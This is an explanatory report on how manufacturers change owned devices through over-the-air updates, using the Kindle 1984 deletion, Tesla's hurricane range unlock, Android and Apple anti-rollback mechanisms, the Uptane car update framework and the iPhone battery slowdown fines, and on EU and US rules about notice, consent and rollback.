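# Consent, notice and rollback when over-the-air updates change how a device behaves

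## What changes when a manufacturer updates a device someone owns

A manufacturer can change how a car, phone, e-reader or robot works long after the sale by sending it new software wirelessly. These updates repair faults, close security holes and add features, but they can also slow a device down, remove a function or lock out another company's parts. They can change more than they used to because ordinary products now contain more software. In a modern car, code controls everything from the infotainment screen to driver assistance and battery management (Clougher, 2026, *The Upsides And Downsides Of Over-The-Air Software Updates For Modern Cars*). Buyers, manufacturers, courts and regulators disagree about how much say the owner should have in these changes and who should bear the loss when an update makes the product worse.

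In mid-July 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from the Kindle e-readers of customers who had bought them, and refunded the price. A third party without the rights had listed the editions through the Kindle store's self-service platform, and Amazon pulled them after hearing from the rights holder. Amazon told customers by e-mail after the deletion, and the e-mail wrongly implied that the publisher had withdrawn the books. *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* (Italie, 2009) reported that an Amazon spokesman corrected the explanation and promised that the company would not remove books in such circumstances again. Within a week, the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, had called Amazon's handling of the matter "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles" (Associated Press, *Amazon.com CEO apologizes for Orwell incident*,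 2009).

Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student in Michigan, lost more than the refund covered. He had been annotating *1984* for a summer assignment, and his notes now pointed to passages that Amazon had deleted. Gawronski and another customer sued, and Amazon settled that September. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) printed the central clause. For Kindles bought and used in the United States, Amazon agreed not to delete or modify works remotely unless the user consented, the user sought a refund or failed to pay, a court or regulator ordered it, or the step was reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network. Amazon also paid $150,000 to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and it had already offered affected customers either the book back or $30. The agreement restricted when Amazon could delete books remotely but did not remove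 its technical ability to do so.

In the opposite case, Tesla increased the range of some owners' cars as Hurricane Irma approached Florida in September 2017. An owner in a mandatory evacuation zone had asked the company for about 30 more miles. The car's battery pack could store 75 kilowatt-hours (kWh), but Tesla had sold it as a cheaper 60 kWh version and limited it with software. Owners could pay thousands of dollars to lift the limit later. Tesla lifted it temporarily, free of charge, for this driver and then for others in the region who had not asked. According to Electrek's *Tesla remotely extends range of vehicles for free in Florida* (2017), one of them found almost 40 extra miles and a new "75" badge on the car's display, and had no idea why. Most owners discovered the change when they started their cars, wrote Korosec (2017) in *Why Tesla Was Right to Extend Its Cars’ Battery Life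 During Irma*. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Unlocks Extra Battery Capacity For Owners Fleeing Hurricanes* (2017) reported that Tesla would remove the extra range on 16 September.

Apart from that first driver, nobody had requested either change, and nobody had a chance to decline. Kindle customers were angry because they had lost something, but Tesla was criticised even though the Florida drivers had gained something, as DW reported in *Tesla hits storm over Irma-fleeing software upgrade* (2017). Korosec thought the backlash was misplaced. That seems right as a judgement of the gesture, though the episode did show people who had never thought about it that a company able to add 40 miles of range to a parked car overnight can also remove them.

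### Firmware, updates and server-side changes

Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs its hardware. According to the *firmware* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, a device cannot write or modify these programs while they are running. A firmware update replaces them between runs.

An over-the-air (OTA) update is software that a device receives over a wireless network and installs without a visit to a workshop or shop. It can be small. UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), the international rule on vehicle software, includes "a change of the configuration parameters" in its definition of a software update. By that definition, the Irma unlocking qualifies even if Tesla changed only a stored limit.

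A server-side change takes place on the manufacturer's computers and installs nothing on the device. A voice assistant may start answering differently even though the speaker's firmware has not changed. The owner has no update to decline and no older version to reinstall. The Kindle deletion falls between a server-side change and an installed update, because Amazon installed no new software but sent an instruction from its systems that removed files stored on customers' devices.

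Updates also differ in purpose. A security update closes a flaw that an attacker could exploit, while a functionality update adds, removes or changes what a device does. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1670* (2023), which has applied to phones and tablets since 20 June 2025, uses narrower definitions. It defines a security update as one whose "main purpose" is to make the device more secure, a corrective update as one that fixes bugs and malfunctions, and a functionality update as one whose main purpose is to implement new functions. An update designed to remove a function does not clearly fit any of these definitions. The regulation also lets a manufacturer combine all three kinds in one package. The European Commission corrected other parts of the text in December 2025 but did not change these definitions.

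### Five powers an owner might have

Control over an update consists of five powers: to be told about it, postpone it, refuse it, reverse it, and be compensated for what it takes away. An owner may have any one of them without the others.

Notice means being told what an update will do, ideally before it runs. Much of what UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) gives drivers is notice. Before an over-the-air update, the vehicle user must be able to learn its purpose, the changes it makes to the vehicle's functions, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable in the meantime. The stated purpose may include whether the update is for a recall, safety or security. None of these items lets the user refuse the update. The right to notice is also weaker than it appears, because the regulation defines "vehicle user" to include an employee of a fleet manager or of the manufacturer,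 as well as the driver and the owner.

Deferral lets an owner pick a convenient time, but the update still arrives in the end. Refusal gives the owner more control and takes two forms. With consent, nothing changes until the owner agrees to a particular update, and the owner is free to turn it down. With an opt-out, updates install automatically unless the owner finds the setting that stops them. The European Union chose the opt-out for security updates to consumer products in its Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Under the act, manufacturers should make installation automatic and give users a clear and easy way to switch it off. The preamble adds that manufacturers should also let users approve each installation as a final step, which is closer to consent for those who use it.

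Owners who can refuse an update may still be unable to undo one already installed. Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version, and many devices block it with anti-rollback protection, a check that rejects older software even if it is genuine. With behavioural restoration, the manufacturer instead issues a new version that brings back the old behaviour and keeps the later security fixes, but the owner cannot do this alone. An update to a car can meet the objective of UN Regulation No. 156 and still make the car worse to drive. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, summarised that objective as ensuring that a vehicle's software complies, and continues to comply, with the vehicle's type approval, the official clearance for a model.

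The EU's phone rules provide something close to a right to have an update reversed, but they don't let owners refuse it. If a functionality update harms a smartphone's performance, the manufacturer must modify the operating system so that the phone performs at least as well as before, within a reasonable time and free of charge. This duty doesn't apply if the user explicitly consented to the negative impact beforehand, so an owner who agreed has a weaker claim than one who was never asked. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to disclose bad effects in advance, but also to collect agreement with a prompt that few people will read.

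Compensation requires no feature in the device, only a seller willing to pay or a law that makes it pay. Amazon refunded Kindle customers immediately, but it gave them no advance notice and no way to postpone or refuse the deletion. Weeks later, it chose to offer the books back. The Florida Tesla drivers could not refuse their change either, and Tesla alone decided when to reverse it.

### What the update is for

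How much weight an owner's refusal deserves depends partly on the reason for the change. Six purposes cover most of the disputed cases, several of which Edwards (2026), in *You Don’t Own What You Bought. Here’s the Proof*, brings together:

- fixing a hazard, as when Tesla remotely limited some batteries after a car fire in 2019;
- closing a security flaw, the usual argument for installing updates without waiting for the owner;
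- protecting ageing hardware, as when Apple slowed iPhones with worn batteries to prevent sudden shutdowns;
- commercial restriction, as when HP printers stop accepting cartridges that worked the month before;
- replacing a feature, as when the speaker maker Sonos issued a new app in 2024 that lacked alarms and sleep timers;
- ending support, as when Spotify disabled the Car Thing, a $90 music player for cars.

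Some changes start with another party's legal claim. Google removed group volume controls from its speakers after losing a patent dispute with Sonos, and the Kindle deletion began with a complaint from a rights holder. These changes are closest to commercial restrictions, because the company reduced its own legal risk by taking something away from customers, although it had less choice than HP did. In the Irma unlocking, Tesla suspended a commercial restriction for safety reasons.

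Edwards concludes from ten such cases that the bargain of connected products "runs one way", with companies deciding when a product improves and when it degrades. The cases support the claim that companies decide, but they cannot show how often updates do harm, because Edwards selected them as grievances. The same article also describes updates that helped. Edwards's iPhone 7 rebooted almost every time it took a photo with the flash, until the update that slowed it down also fixed the fault. Updates also improved the five Teslas that Edwards has owned.

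Updates can be hard to sort by purpose. That iPhone update both protected the hardware and slowed the phone. Tesla's battery limit was a response to a fire, but it also reduced the range people had paid for. Names are also an unreliable guide to purpose. HP, for example, calls the feature that rejects cartridges Dynamic Security.

How an update is classified affects the manufacturer's legal duties. The phone regulation classifies updates by their "main purpose", and its duty to restore lost performance refers only to functionality updates. Read literally, that duty would not cover an update that slowed the phone if its main purpose was to fix a security flaw. A manufacturer that can describe the purpose of its own update therefore has some influence over which rules apply.

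Mixing purposes in one update also makes it harder to refuse. An owner who dislikes a redesigned interface may have to go without the security fix in the same package. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions "where technically feasible", so that users don't have to install one to get the other. The effect of this rule will depend on who judges feasibility, since the manufacturer knows far more than anyone else about how hard its code is to separate.

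### Owned hardware, licensed software

One argument is that a device belongs to its buyer, so nobody else may alter it. Jay Edelson, a lawyer whose firm took up the Kindle customers' case, argued along these lines that if Amazon had shipped someone a printed book by mistake, it could not climb in through the window, take the book back and leave the money. ABA Journal's *'Big Brother' Amazon Deleted Orwell E-Books, Some Say; Lawyer Threatens Suit* repeated his remark.

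The buyer of a printed book owns all of it, but the buyer of a connected device owns the hardware and usually holds the software under a licence, which is permission to use a copy on the manufacturer's terms. Under Amazon's Kindle agreement, customers licensed their e-books and did not own them, and Amazon claimed a right to alter the service. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* noted that lawyers nevertheless argued that the agreement did not clearly allow Amazon to delete a book a customer had already bought. Gawronski concluded, in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009), that "when I buy a book on the Kindle, I don't really own it".

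Owning the hardware can also give a buyer less control than it seems to. The Florida drivers owned a full 75 kWh battery pack but could not use a fifth of its capacity until Tesla changed the software. Tesla could fairly answer that these buyers had chosen a cheaper car with less range and got what they paid for. But if so, Tesla sold them a permitted level of performance, enforced by software, and not simply a battery. Most owners also cannot avoid such limits by installing different software. The European Commission accepts in the preamble to its phone regulation that owners find it impossible, or extremely difficult, to replace the operating system, which the manufacturer chooses and maintains.

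The Kindle lawsuit could have shown how a court would divide these rights, but it settled before any court ruled on the plaintiffs' claims. Parekh, in *Amazon Settles Kindle Digital Book Deletion for $150K*, observed that the settlement offered no guidance on digital rights and online property. The plaintiffs had claimed breach of contract, which depends on the licence. They had also claimed conversion and trespass to chattels, old remedies for taking or interfering with another person's movable property, and a violation of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which lets people sue over unauthorised access or damage to their computers.

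Many devices also depend on computers that the buyer never sees. Amazon ultimately controlled the wireless connection that delivered books to the Kindle, and that connection made both convenient purchases and the deletion possible. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) treats a product's "remote data processing solutions" as part of the product, which makes the manufacturer answerable for their security but does not give the buyer any ownership of them. After Spotify disabled the Car Thing, owners still had the hardware they had paid for, but it no longer played music.

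## How an update is delivered, installed and locked in

A manufacturer makes most of the decisions about an over-the-air update before the device downloads anything. The owner gets a say late in the process, mostly over timing, and often loses it once the new version has started successfully. An Android phone is a good example to follow from start to finish because Google publishes the steps for phone makers in the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*.

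### From build to restart

Engineers at the manufacturer and its suppliers first build an image, a complete copy of the software as it will be stored on the device. Only these companies can stop the change at this stage, either by deciding against it or by finding a fault in testing.

The manufacturer then signs the image by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the image changes, and signing that hash with a private key that it keeps secret. The device holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. A valid signature proves that the software came from the manufacturer and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not prove that the owner will like the update, because the manufacturer can also sign an update that removes a feature. The holder of the private key can stop an update by not signing it.

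Next, a server controls which devices get the update. Each phone periodically checks with the server, which either offers it a new version or doesn't. Through the server, the manufacturer can withhold the update from one model or, in a staged rollout, from all devices outside a small first group. Google's update software has a button that lets the owner check early.

Owners can first interfere with an update when it downloads, if only by keeping the phone off the network. According to the Android Open Source Project, users no longer start these updates. It recommends scheduling them for when the phone is idle and on Wi-Fi, such as overnight, but lets each manufacturer choose other rules. Owners may not know an update is in progress. Some used to miss updates because their phones had no room for the package. Android 8.0 added a way to write each piece of the update straight to its destination,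 using roughly 100 kibibytes of temporary storage, so a full phone is no longer much of an obstacle.

After writing the new software, the phone reads it all back and compares the software's hash with the expected one. If the hashes don't match, the update stops, and the phone may try again with a different package. The owner has no part in this check, which detects corruption and forgery but not unwelcome changes.

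The new version doesn't run until the phone restarts. The manufacturer may prompt the owner to restart, but it doesn't have to, and without a prompt the update takes effect the next time the phone restarts for any reason. The owner can defer the update only while the phone stays on, so it also takes effect if the battery runs out and the phone is turned back on.

### Two slots, but no lasting choice

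The phone can install an update while its owner is using it because it has two sets of storage partitions, called slots A and B. If the phone is running from A, the update software marks B as unusable, writes the new version there, verifies it and sets the phone to start from B next time. When the phone restarts, the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, tries B. If B fails to start after several attempts, the bootloader goes back to A, where the old version is still intact. If B starts, another program checks it for corruption and marks it as successful.

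As a result, a faulty update that might once have left owners with an unusable phone now requires only a restart, and manufacturers have fewer phones to repair or replace.

The fallback doesn't give owners who dislike the new version a way back to the old one. It depends on whether the new version starts, and a version that drops a favourite feature or drains the battery can still start normally. To count as successful, a slot only has to be able to boot, run and update itself. When the next update begins, the phone marks its current version as successful even if the user interface keeps crashing, because the manufacturer can fix that with another update. The next update then overwrites the old version in slot A. Until then, the phone holds a complete copy of the old software, but the owner has no ordinary setting for starting it. Google's update software typically doesn't tell owners whether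 the phone started the new version or fell back.

### Why a phone rejects genuine older software

Many phones also reject older software that the owner obtains separately. The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* describes the kind of attack this is meant to prevent. An attacker finds a flaw that gives control of a phone only until it restarts, and uses that control to install an older version of Android with a worse flaw. The attacker then restarts the phone into the older version and uses the worse flaw to gain permanent control, including the power to turn off updates. A signature check doesn't prevent this, because the manufacturer signed the older version.

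Android's defence is a counter. As the Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes it, every signed image carries one or more numbers called rollback indexes, and the phone stores the highest values it has accepted in storage that reveals tampering. A locked phone accepts an image only if, for every index *n*,

rollback index *n* of the image ≥ stored rollback index *n* of the phone.

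Suppose a phone's counter is at 5 and, for simplicity, each version's index equals its version number. The phone accepts version 7 because 7 is greater than 5. The counter stays at 5 during the first start so that the phone can return to version 5 if version 7 fails. After the phone marks version 7 as successful, the bootloader raises the counter to 7, which in one suggested design happens at the next restart. If the owner dislikes version 7 and tries to install a correctly signed, unaltered copy of version 6, the phone rejects it because 6 is less than 7. The phone would also reject version 5, even though a copy may still be in the other slot.

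In practice, the index rises less often than the version number. Manufacturers are supposed to increase it as they fix security flaws, and it defaults to zero if they never set it. Several releases in a row can share an index, and the counter allows the phone to move freely between them. How far back an owner can go therefore depends on how the manufacturer sets the index. The phone has no way to detect whether the manufacturer raised it because of a serious flaw or merely to keep people on the latest version.

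Engineers could set the counter to allow some rollback. For operating systems that let users return to an earlier version, the Android Open Source Project recommends storing the highest value at which every usable slot can still start. In the example, the counter would stay at 5 while version 5 remained in the other slot, so the owner or an attacker could go back to it. When version 8 overwrote version 5, the counter would rise to 7, so the owner would always have one earlier version available. Android itself supports a return only when the new version fails. Google made Verified Boot, including rollback protection, compulsory for phones launching with Android 9, according to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*.

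The counter can also make the two-slot fallback fail. Google's May 2026 update for the Pixel 10 series raised the bootloader's anti-rollback version, and 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) reproduced Google's warning that owners would no longer be able to install and start older Android 16 builds. After the update, the inactive slot still holds the old bootloader. If the owner then installs software that fails to start in the active slot, the phone falls back to the other slot, rejects the old bootloader and won't start at all. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* tells people who install software manually to load the full update a second time, so that both slots hold a version the phone will accept. Google gave a similar warning for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series a year earlier.

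Few owners install an older version by hand, so the Pixel change mostly affects developers and enthusiasts, for whom the risk is serious. Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reported that Google's teams have tools that can revive phones stuck in the deeper recovery modes, but that owners cannot get them. Android's design includes an unlocked state in which the bootloader ignores the counter, but unlocking a phone erases the owner's data.

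### OnePlus and the one-way fuse

A manufacturer can make the counter physically irreversible. Some processors contain e-fuses, microscopic fuses that no software can restore once they are blown. As Android Authority explained, an update to a new security version blows one of them with a voltage spike.

In January 2026, phone enthusiasts reported that the Chinese manufacturer OnePlus had started using updates to block downgrades without announcing it. The reports covered builds 16.0.3.500, .501 and .503 of ColorOS, the software on its phones in China, for the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15 and the Ace 5 series. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) relayed the central claim that installing one of these builds blew a fuse in the phone, which only a new motherboard would reverse. Anyone who then installed older software, official or home-made,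 risked bricking the phone. Developers quoted in 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* warned that existing rescue tools would fail. OnePlus had also withdrawn the official downgrade packages for the OnePlus 13.

OnePlus confirmed the block on 27 January, but its statement did not mention a fuse. The company told Android Authority that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update (*Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it*, 2026). It said the same applied to phones running OxygenOS, its international software. The evidence for the block is therefore strong, but the evidence for the fuse comes from developers and the sites that repeated their findings. The build numbers in the company's statement begin with 16.0.2, while those in the developers'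 reports begin with 16.0.3.

The pause could be temporary even though a blown fuse is permanent, because OnePlus could reissue an older version of its software with the newer security number, and phones with a blown fuse would accept it. DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!*, one of the earliest reports, later noted that the company had begun releasing downgrade packages again, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show how OnePlus made the packages. DroidWin also asked why a measure that improved security should be temporary, and OnePlus has not given a convincing answer. Owners whose phones no longer worked had to contact customer support, and Beebom reported that the company did not say whether it would repair them for free.

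Google announced the same kind of protection when it locked the Pixel 6 to Android 13, while OnePlus explained its own only after people had bricked their phones.

### Apple's approval server

Apple can block older versions without waiting for each phone's counter to rise. An iPhone or iPad must get approval from an Apple server every time it installs or updates its operating system. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the device sends the server a hash of each part of the software, its chip's identification number and a random number. The server compares the hashes with those of the versions Apple currently permits. If they match, the server signs an approval that includes the chip's number, and the device checks this approval when it starts.

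The chip's number ties the approval to one device, so nobody can reuse it on another. The random number helps prevent anyone from saving an approval and using it after Apple has stopped issuing approvals for that software. Macs left on the Full Security setting go through the same check.

Apple can block installation of an old version of iOS by removing it from the list of approved versions on its server. Owners then can't install that version, even if they have a perfect copy of it and a phone that once ran it. Apple can do this for every device at once, including those whose owners have never installed the newer version. This method is more flexible than a fuse because Apple could in principle approve the old version again, but only Apple can make that decision. Owners also can't reinstall the system without a connection to Apple's servers.

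### Cars and the Uptane framework

A car is harder to update than a phone because it contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run everything from the engine to the windows. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) describes the usual sequence, in which the unit that handles the car's wireless connection downloads a package, verifies it and distributes it to the right control units, which install it. The control units depend heavily on one another, so a failed update may leave the car undrivable. The paper lists receiving safety updates "often without being aware of the change" as a benefit to customers, though owners who care about notice might consider it a drawback.

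Uptane is a framework for protecting this process, and *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a proposal for a more efficient successor, calls it the current industry standard. The Uptane standard divides control between two servers. The Image repository holds the software, with signatures that people at the carmaker or its suppliers create relatively infrequently. The Director repository is mostly automated, and picks the software for each individual car. An update goes through these steps:

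1. The car sends the Director a signed list of the software on its control units.
2. The Director compares the list with its own database, works out which versions are compatible and signs instructions for that car.
3. The car's main update unit checks that the instructions match the signed records in the Image repository, then downloads the software and verifies it.
4. Each control unit checks its own software and installs it when conditions allow, for example when the car is parked.
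5. The control units report the result.

The division is meant to ensure that an attacker who breaks into only one server cannot run malicious software on a control unit that performs all the checks. Less powerful units may check only the Director's signature, which gives them weaker protection.

The owner has no role in this sequence unless the carmaker adds a consent prompt, which Uptane allows but doesn't require. By default, according to Uptane's deployment guide, only the carmaker decides which updates go to which control units. Dealers, mechanics, fleet managers and drivers have no say, partly for legal reasons.

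The same guide shows that a veto over updates is technically possible, so carmakers are choosing not to give ordinary owners one. A rental company or an army can run its own Director and have full control over which of the carmaker's updates its vehicles install. Alternatively, the vehicles can require approval from both the carmaker's Director and the fleet's, so that neither side can install anything alone. The guide also describes a negotiation in which the carmaker proposes a set of updates and an outside party accepts it or suggests another. All of these arrangements depend on the carmaker's cooperation, and a private buyer has far less bargaining power than a rental company.

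Unless the carmaker gives owners an authorised way to refuse an update, an owner who blocks one does what an attacker would do, and the software cannot distinguish refusal from sabotage. The Uptane standard's list of threats includes cutting off network traffic, feeding the car old updates and blocking selected parts of a bundle. An owner who wanted only part of a bundle would have to do the last of these.

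Uptane's rollback protection similarly lets the carmaker, but not the owner, return to older software. A control unit rejects any image whose release counter is lower than that of its previous image. If the carmaker decides that its latest software is unreliable, it can give the older image a higher counter, sign the new record with keys it keeps offline and send the old software out again. Uptane describes this as cumbersome but recommends it over leaving the counters unchanged, which would let an attacker in control of the Director install obsolete software. An owner who regrets an update has to persuade the carmaker to reissue the old software or attempt a behavioural restoration.

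### Changes that skip installation

Sometimes the manufacturer can change a car's behavior without sending a new image. Uptane lets the Director attach "dynamic directions", such as a flag that turns on navigation in one car but not another. The control unit reads the flag while installing or updating its software, so some of the usual checks still apply. But the change is very small and specific to one vehicle, and the carmaker can make it on demand.

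A purely server-side change skips the signature check, the switch of slots and the restart, because nothing is installed on the device. A smart speaker, for example, may send each spoken command to a program on the manufacturer's computers. If the company replaces that program, the next command goes to the new one. If the company asks for consent only when it installs an update on the speaker, it never asks the owner about this change. It could ask separately, in an app or by e-mail, but it can make the change without an answer. The owner can avoid the change only by disconnecting the speaker, which then stops responding to commands.

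When Apple removes an old version from its approval list, the phone likewise stays the same, but its owner can no longer install that version. Manufacturers can also combine the two methods by including an inactive feature in an ordinary update and switching it on from a server months later. An owner who agreed to that update consented before the device's behaviour changed, and perhaps before the company had decided how to change it.

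## What owners are told before an update: the iPhone slowdowns and the rules on notice

Most owners learn what an update will do from its release note, the short text shown with the download button. The manufacturer writes both the software and the note, and owners rarely have another way to learn an update's effects before installing it. In 2017, Apple released an update that slowed down older iPhones, and the release note did not mention the slowdown. Regulators in Italy and France penalised the company, and EU lawmakers later used a slowed-down smartphone as their example when they banned businesses from concealing an update's harmful effects.

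### How Apple slowed older iPhones

Lithium-ion batteries become less able to deliver short bursts of power as they age. When a phone's processor suddenly draws more power, a worn battery's voltage may drop below the level that some components need. The phone then switches off without warning, partly to protect those components, even if the battery still holds plenty of charge. Italy's competition authority (AGCM, 2018) found that Apple had known about these shutdowns since at least the first quarter of 2016. In an internal e-mail that April, the company told staff how to answer iPhone 6s owners whose phones were shutting down with more than 10% of their charge left. One suggested reply was to advise owners to keep their phone's software up to date.

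The next major version of that software, iOS 10, made the problem worse. Apple released it in September 2016 alongside the iPhone 7, and offered nearly all the new functions to owners of the iPhone 6 and 6s, which had smaller batteries and simpler processors. Apple did not warn those owners that the new system would demand more power. According to data that Apple gave AGCM, service jobs for battery problems and sudden shutdowns on those two models rose from about 2,500 in August 2016 to about 12,000 in January 2017. Those figures exclude a batch of iPhone 6s units whose faulty batteries Apple was replacing for free. Winter may explain part of the rise, because batteries deliver less power in the cold.

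In January 2017, Apple released iOS 10.2.1, which limited the phone's performance to reduce peaks in power demand. On phones with badly worn batteries, apps could take longer to open, scrolling could become less smooth, the screen could dim, the speaker could play more quietly and the camera flash could stop working. Apple told Italy's competition authority, AGCM, that the change did not affect calls, photo quality, GPS or payments, and that some owners might notice no difference. Apple intended the update to reduce sudden shutdowns, and it reported that among owners who had experienced them, shutdowns fell by more than 80% on the iPhone 6s and more than 70% on the iPhone 6.

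Owners could not have learned about the slowdown from the release notes. The January note listed only bug fixes and better security. In February, Apple added that the update improved power management during peak workloads to avoid unexpected shutdowns. That was accurate, but it described only the benefit. Someone whose phone slowed down had no reason to suspect the battery, and Apple's instructions to its support staff did not explain the slowdown either.

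Owners who didn't want an update could only postpone the prompt, which reappeared up to five times a month. Apple released 22 versions of iOS between September 2016 and January 2018, and AGCM calculated that someone who installed none of them would have received about 70 prompts in 16 months. The download screen did not remind owners that they could not return to an earlier version. Apple told AGCM that allowing this would conflict with the kind of experience it had designed for the iPhone.

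Owners and outside testers eventually worked out the cause. In December 2017, a Reddit post showed that an iPhone 6s scored much higher on Geekbench, a test of processor speed, after it got a new battery. Results on Geekbench's website then suggested that the 6s performed differently between iOS 10.2 and 10.2.1. Apple responded on 20 December with a statement about ageing batteries, reproduced in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone. Here’s Why* (Gray, 2017). Eight days later it apologised in an open letter, available in *Apple Posts Open Letter to Customers on iPhone Slowdown* (iClarified, 2017). *Apple Apologizes for Handling of iPhone Battery Issue* (McMillan, 2017) reported that Apple cut the price of an out-of-warranty battery from $79 to $29 for the iPhone 6 and later models and promised software that would show a battery's condition.

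That software, iOS 11.3, showed battery health and let owners turn the slowdown off. Owners who did so on a worn battery risked a return of the shutdowns. With the iPhone 11, Apple introduced a different performance management system that is always active.

Critics accused Apple of slowing phones to sell new ones. In the apology McMillan covered, Apple replied that it would never "intentionally shorten the life of any Apple product". The fall in shutdowns supports Apple's account of why it wrote the code. But AGCM found internal documents in which Apple listed the long life of iPhones as an obstacle to its sales targets and planned to shorten the replacement cycle. Those documents show that Apple profited when people replaced their phones, not that it designed the update to make them do so.

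Even if Apple's motives were good, owners needed to know why their phones had slowed to decide what to buy. A $79 battery replacement restored full speed, but an owner who thought the whole phone was wearing out might spend hundreds of dollars on another. Apple replaced about 11 million batteries under the discount offer, and in January 2019 it lowered its financial forecast partly because fewer people than expected had upgraded their iPhones. Learning the cause seems to have changed what people bought, although the discount must have helped.

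### Fines and settlements

In 2018, AGCM fined Apple €5 million for the updates and another €5 million for not telling customers how long lithium batteries last and how to maintain and replace them. Each fine was the maximum available, according to AGCM's *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles* (2018).

Besides the poor notice, AGCM objected to the insistent prompts and the lack of an effective way to restore a phone's performance. During the investigation, Apple offered to turn power management off by default and to tell owners more about shutdowns and battery wear. AGCM rejected the offer in April 2018, in part because it would not make up for the harm customers had already suffered.

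In a parallel decision, AGCM fined Samsung €5 million over the Galaxy Note 4, a phone on sale since September 2014. From May 2016, Samsung had repeatedly urged owners to install a version of Android prepared for the newer Note 7. It did not warn them that the new software would strain the older hardware and could cause serious malfunctions. Owners whose warranties had expired then faced high repair bills. Apple had slowed its phones deliberately, while the Note 4's problems were a side effect of software made for a different phone. AGCM treated both as failures to inform, so a manufacturer could be held responsible for harm it had not intended.

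The fines were small for companies of this size. Apple's revenue was about €192 billion in its 2017 financial year, so €10 million was less than half an hour's sales. AGCM also ordered both companies to post a statement on their Italian websites with a link to the decision, which probably did more to inform owners than the fines.

France's consumer-protection agency, the DGCCRF, investigated Apple after a complaint from the association Halt Planned Obsolescence. The agency found that Apple had not told iPhone owners that the iOS 10.2.1 and 11.2 updates could slow down their phones. Apple agreed in February 2020 to pay €25 million. In its press release, translated by iClarified, the agency called the payment a "criminal transaction", meaning a settlement that the Paris prosecutor approved. DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020) cited a French newspaper report that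 the agency had never imposed a higher fine for fraud.

Later that month, Apple agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle a class action in California by American owners, who had also accused it of computer intrusion. The settlement offered owners about $25 for each affected phone and covered models from the iPhone 6 to the iPhone 7 Plus. In November 2020, Apple agreed to pay another $113 million and to be open about how it manages iPhone performance, ending a separate investigation by 34 states and the District of Columbia.

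### The EU ban on concealing harmful effects

AGCM had to rely on general rules against misleading and aggressive selling. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) makes such cases easier by adding two update-related entries to the EU's blacklist of commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority doesn't have to assess whether a practice on the list was unfair.

The first entry, point 23d, bans businesses from withholding the fact that an update "will negatively impact" how a connected product works or how a customer can use digital content or services. The preamble gives the example of a smartphone update that harms the battery, some apps' performance or the whole phone's speed. It also states that the ban covers both security and functionality updates, so a manufacturer can't justify silence by arguing that owners need the security fix. Both of Apple's notes for iOS 10.2.1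 would probably break this rule, the January one because it didn't mention power management and the February one because it didn't mention the slowdown.

Point 23e bans presenting an update as necessary when it only enhances functionality. According to the preamble, security updates are necessary for using a product securely, while updates that improve features are not. The ban stops a manufacturer from citing security to push a redesigned interface. However, the word "only" leaves a large gap, because a manufacturer that adds one security fix to the redesign can probably call the whole package necessary.

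The wording of point 23d is also open to dispute. Apple's update slowed only phones with worn batteries, so a company in its position could argue that it didn't know the update *would* harm any particular phone. The French agency avoided this problem by objecting that Apple had not disclosed a likely effect. A manufacturer in Samsung's position could say that it had not foreseen the malfunctions at all. The preamble makes that defence harder by stating that businesses responsible for developing an update should generally know about its negative effects, but shops and other sellers may rely on reliable information from the developer or a public authority.

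The directive doesn't specify how prominent the warning must be, so it's unclear whether a sentence on a support page is enough. It also gives owners no right to decline or reverse the update. EU sales law deals separately with updates needed to keep a product in conformity.

The Article 29 Working Party, the former EU advisory group of data-protection authorities, had earlier proposed stricter conditions for security updates that install without consent. Manufacturers would have to package such updates separately, leave the software's functions unchanged and inform the user in advance each time. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) quotes these conditions. Apple's January update would have failed them because it combined security fixes with a slowdown. Point 23d would allow the same combination if Apple disclosed it.

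A directive does not usually bind companies by itself. Each EU country must write it into national law, which national authorities then enforce. Governments had until 27 March 2026 to adopt these laws and had to apply them from 27 September 2026. The rules are too new for a case like Apple's to have finished. The Italian investigation took more than eight months, so one that began on that September day and moved at the same pace would end in June 2027.

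The directive also requires sellers to tell buyers, before purchase, the minimum period during which a connected product will receive updates, but only if the producer has given them that information. Sellers don't have to ask for it. If the producer hasn't committed to a period, the seller has none to disclose under this directive.

### The US deception standard and the search for support dates

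The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, applies a more general test. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) sets out this standard and applies it to products that lose features when updates end.

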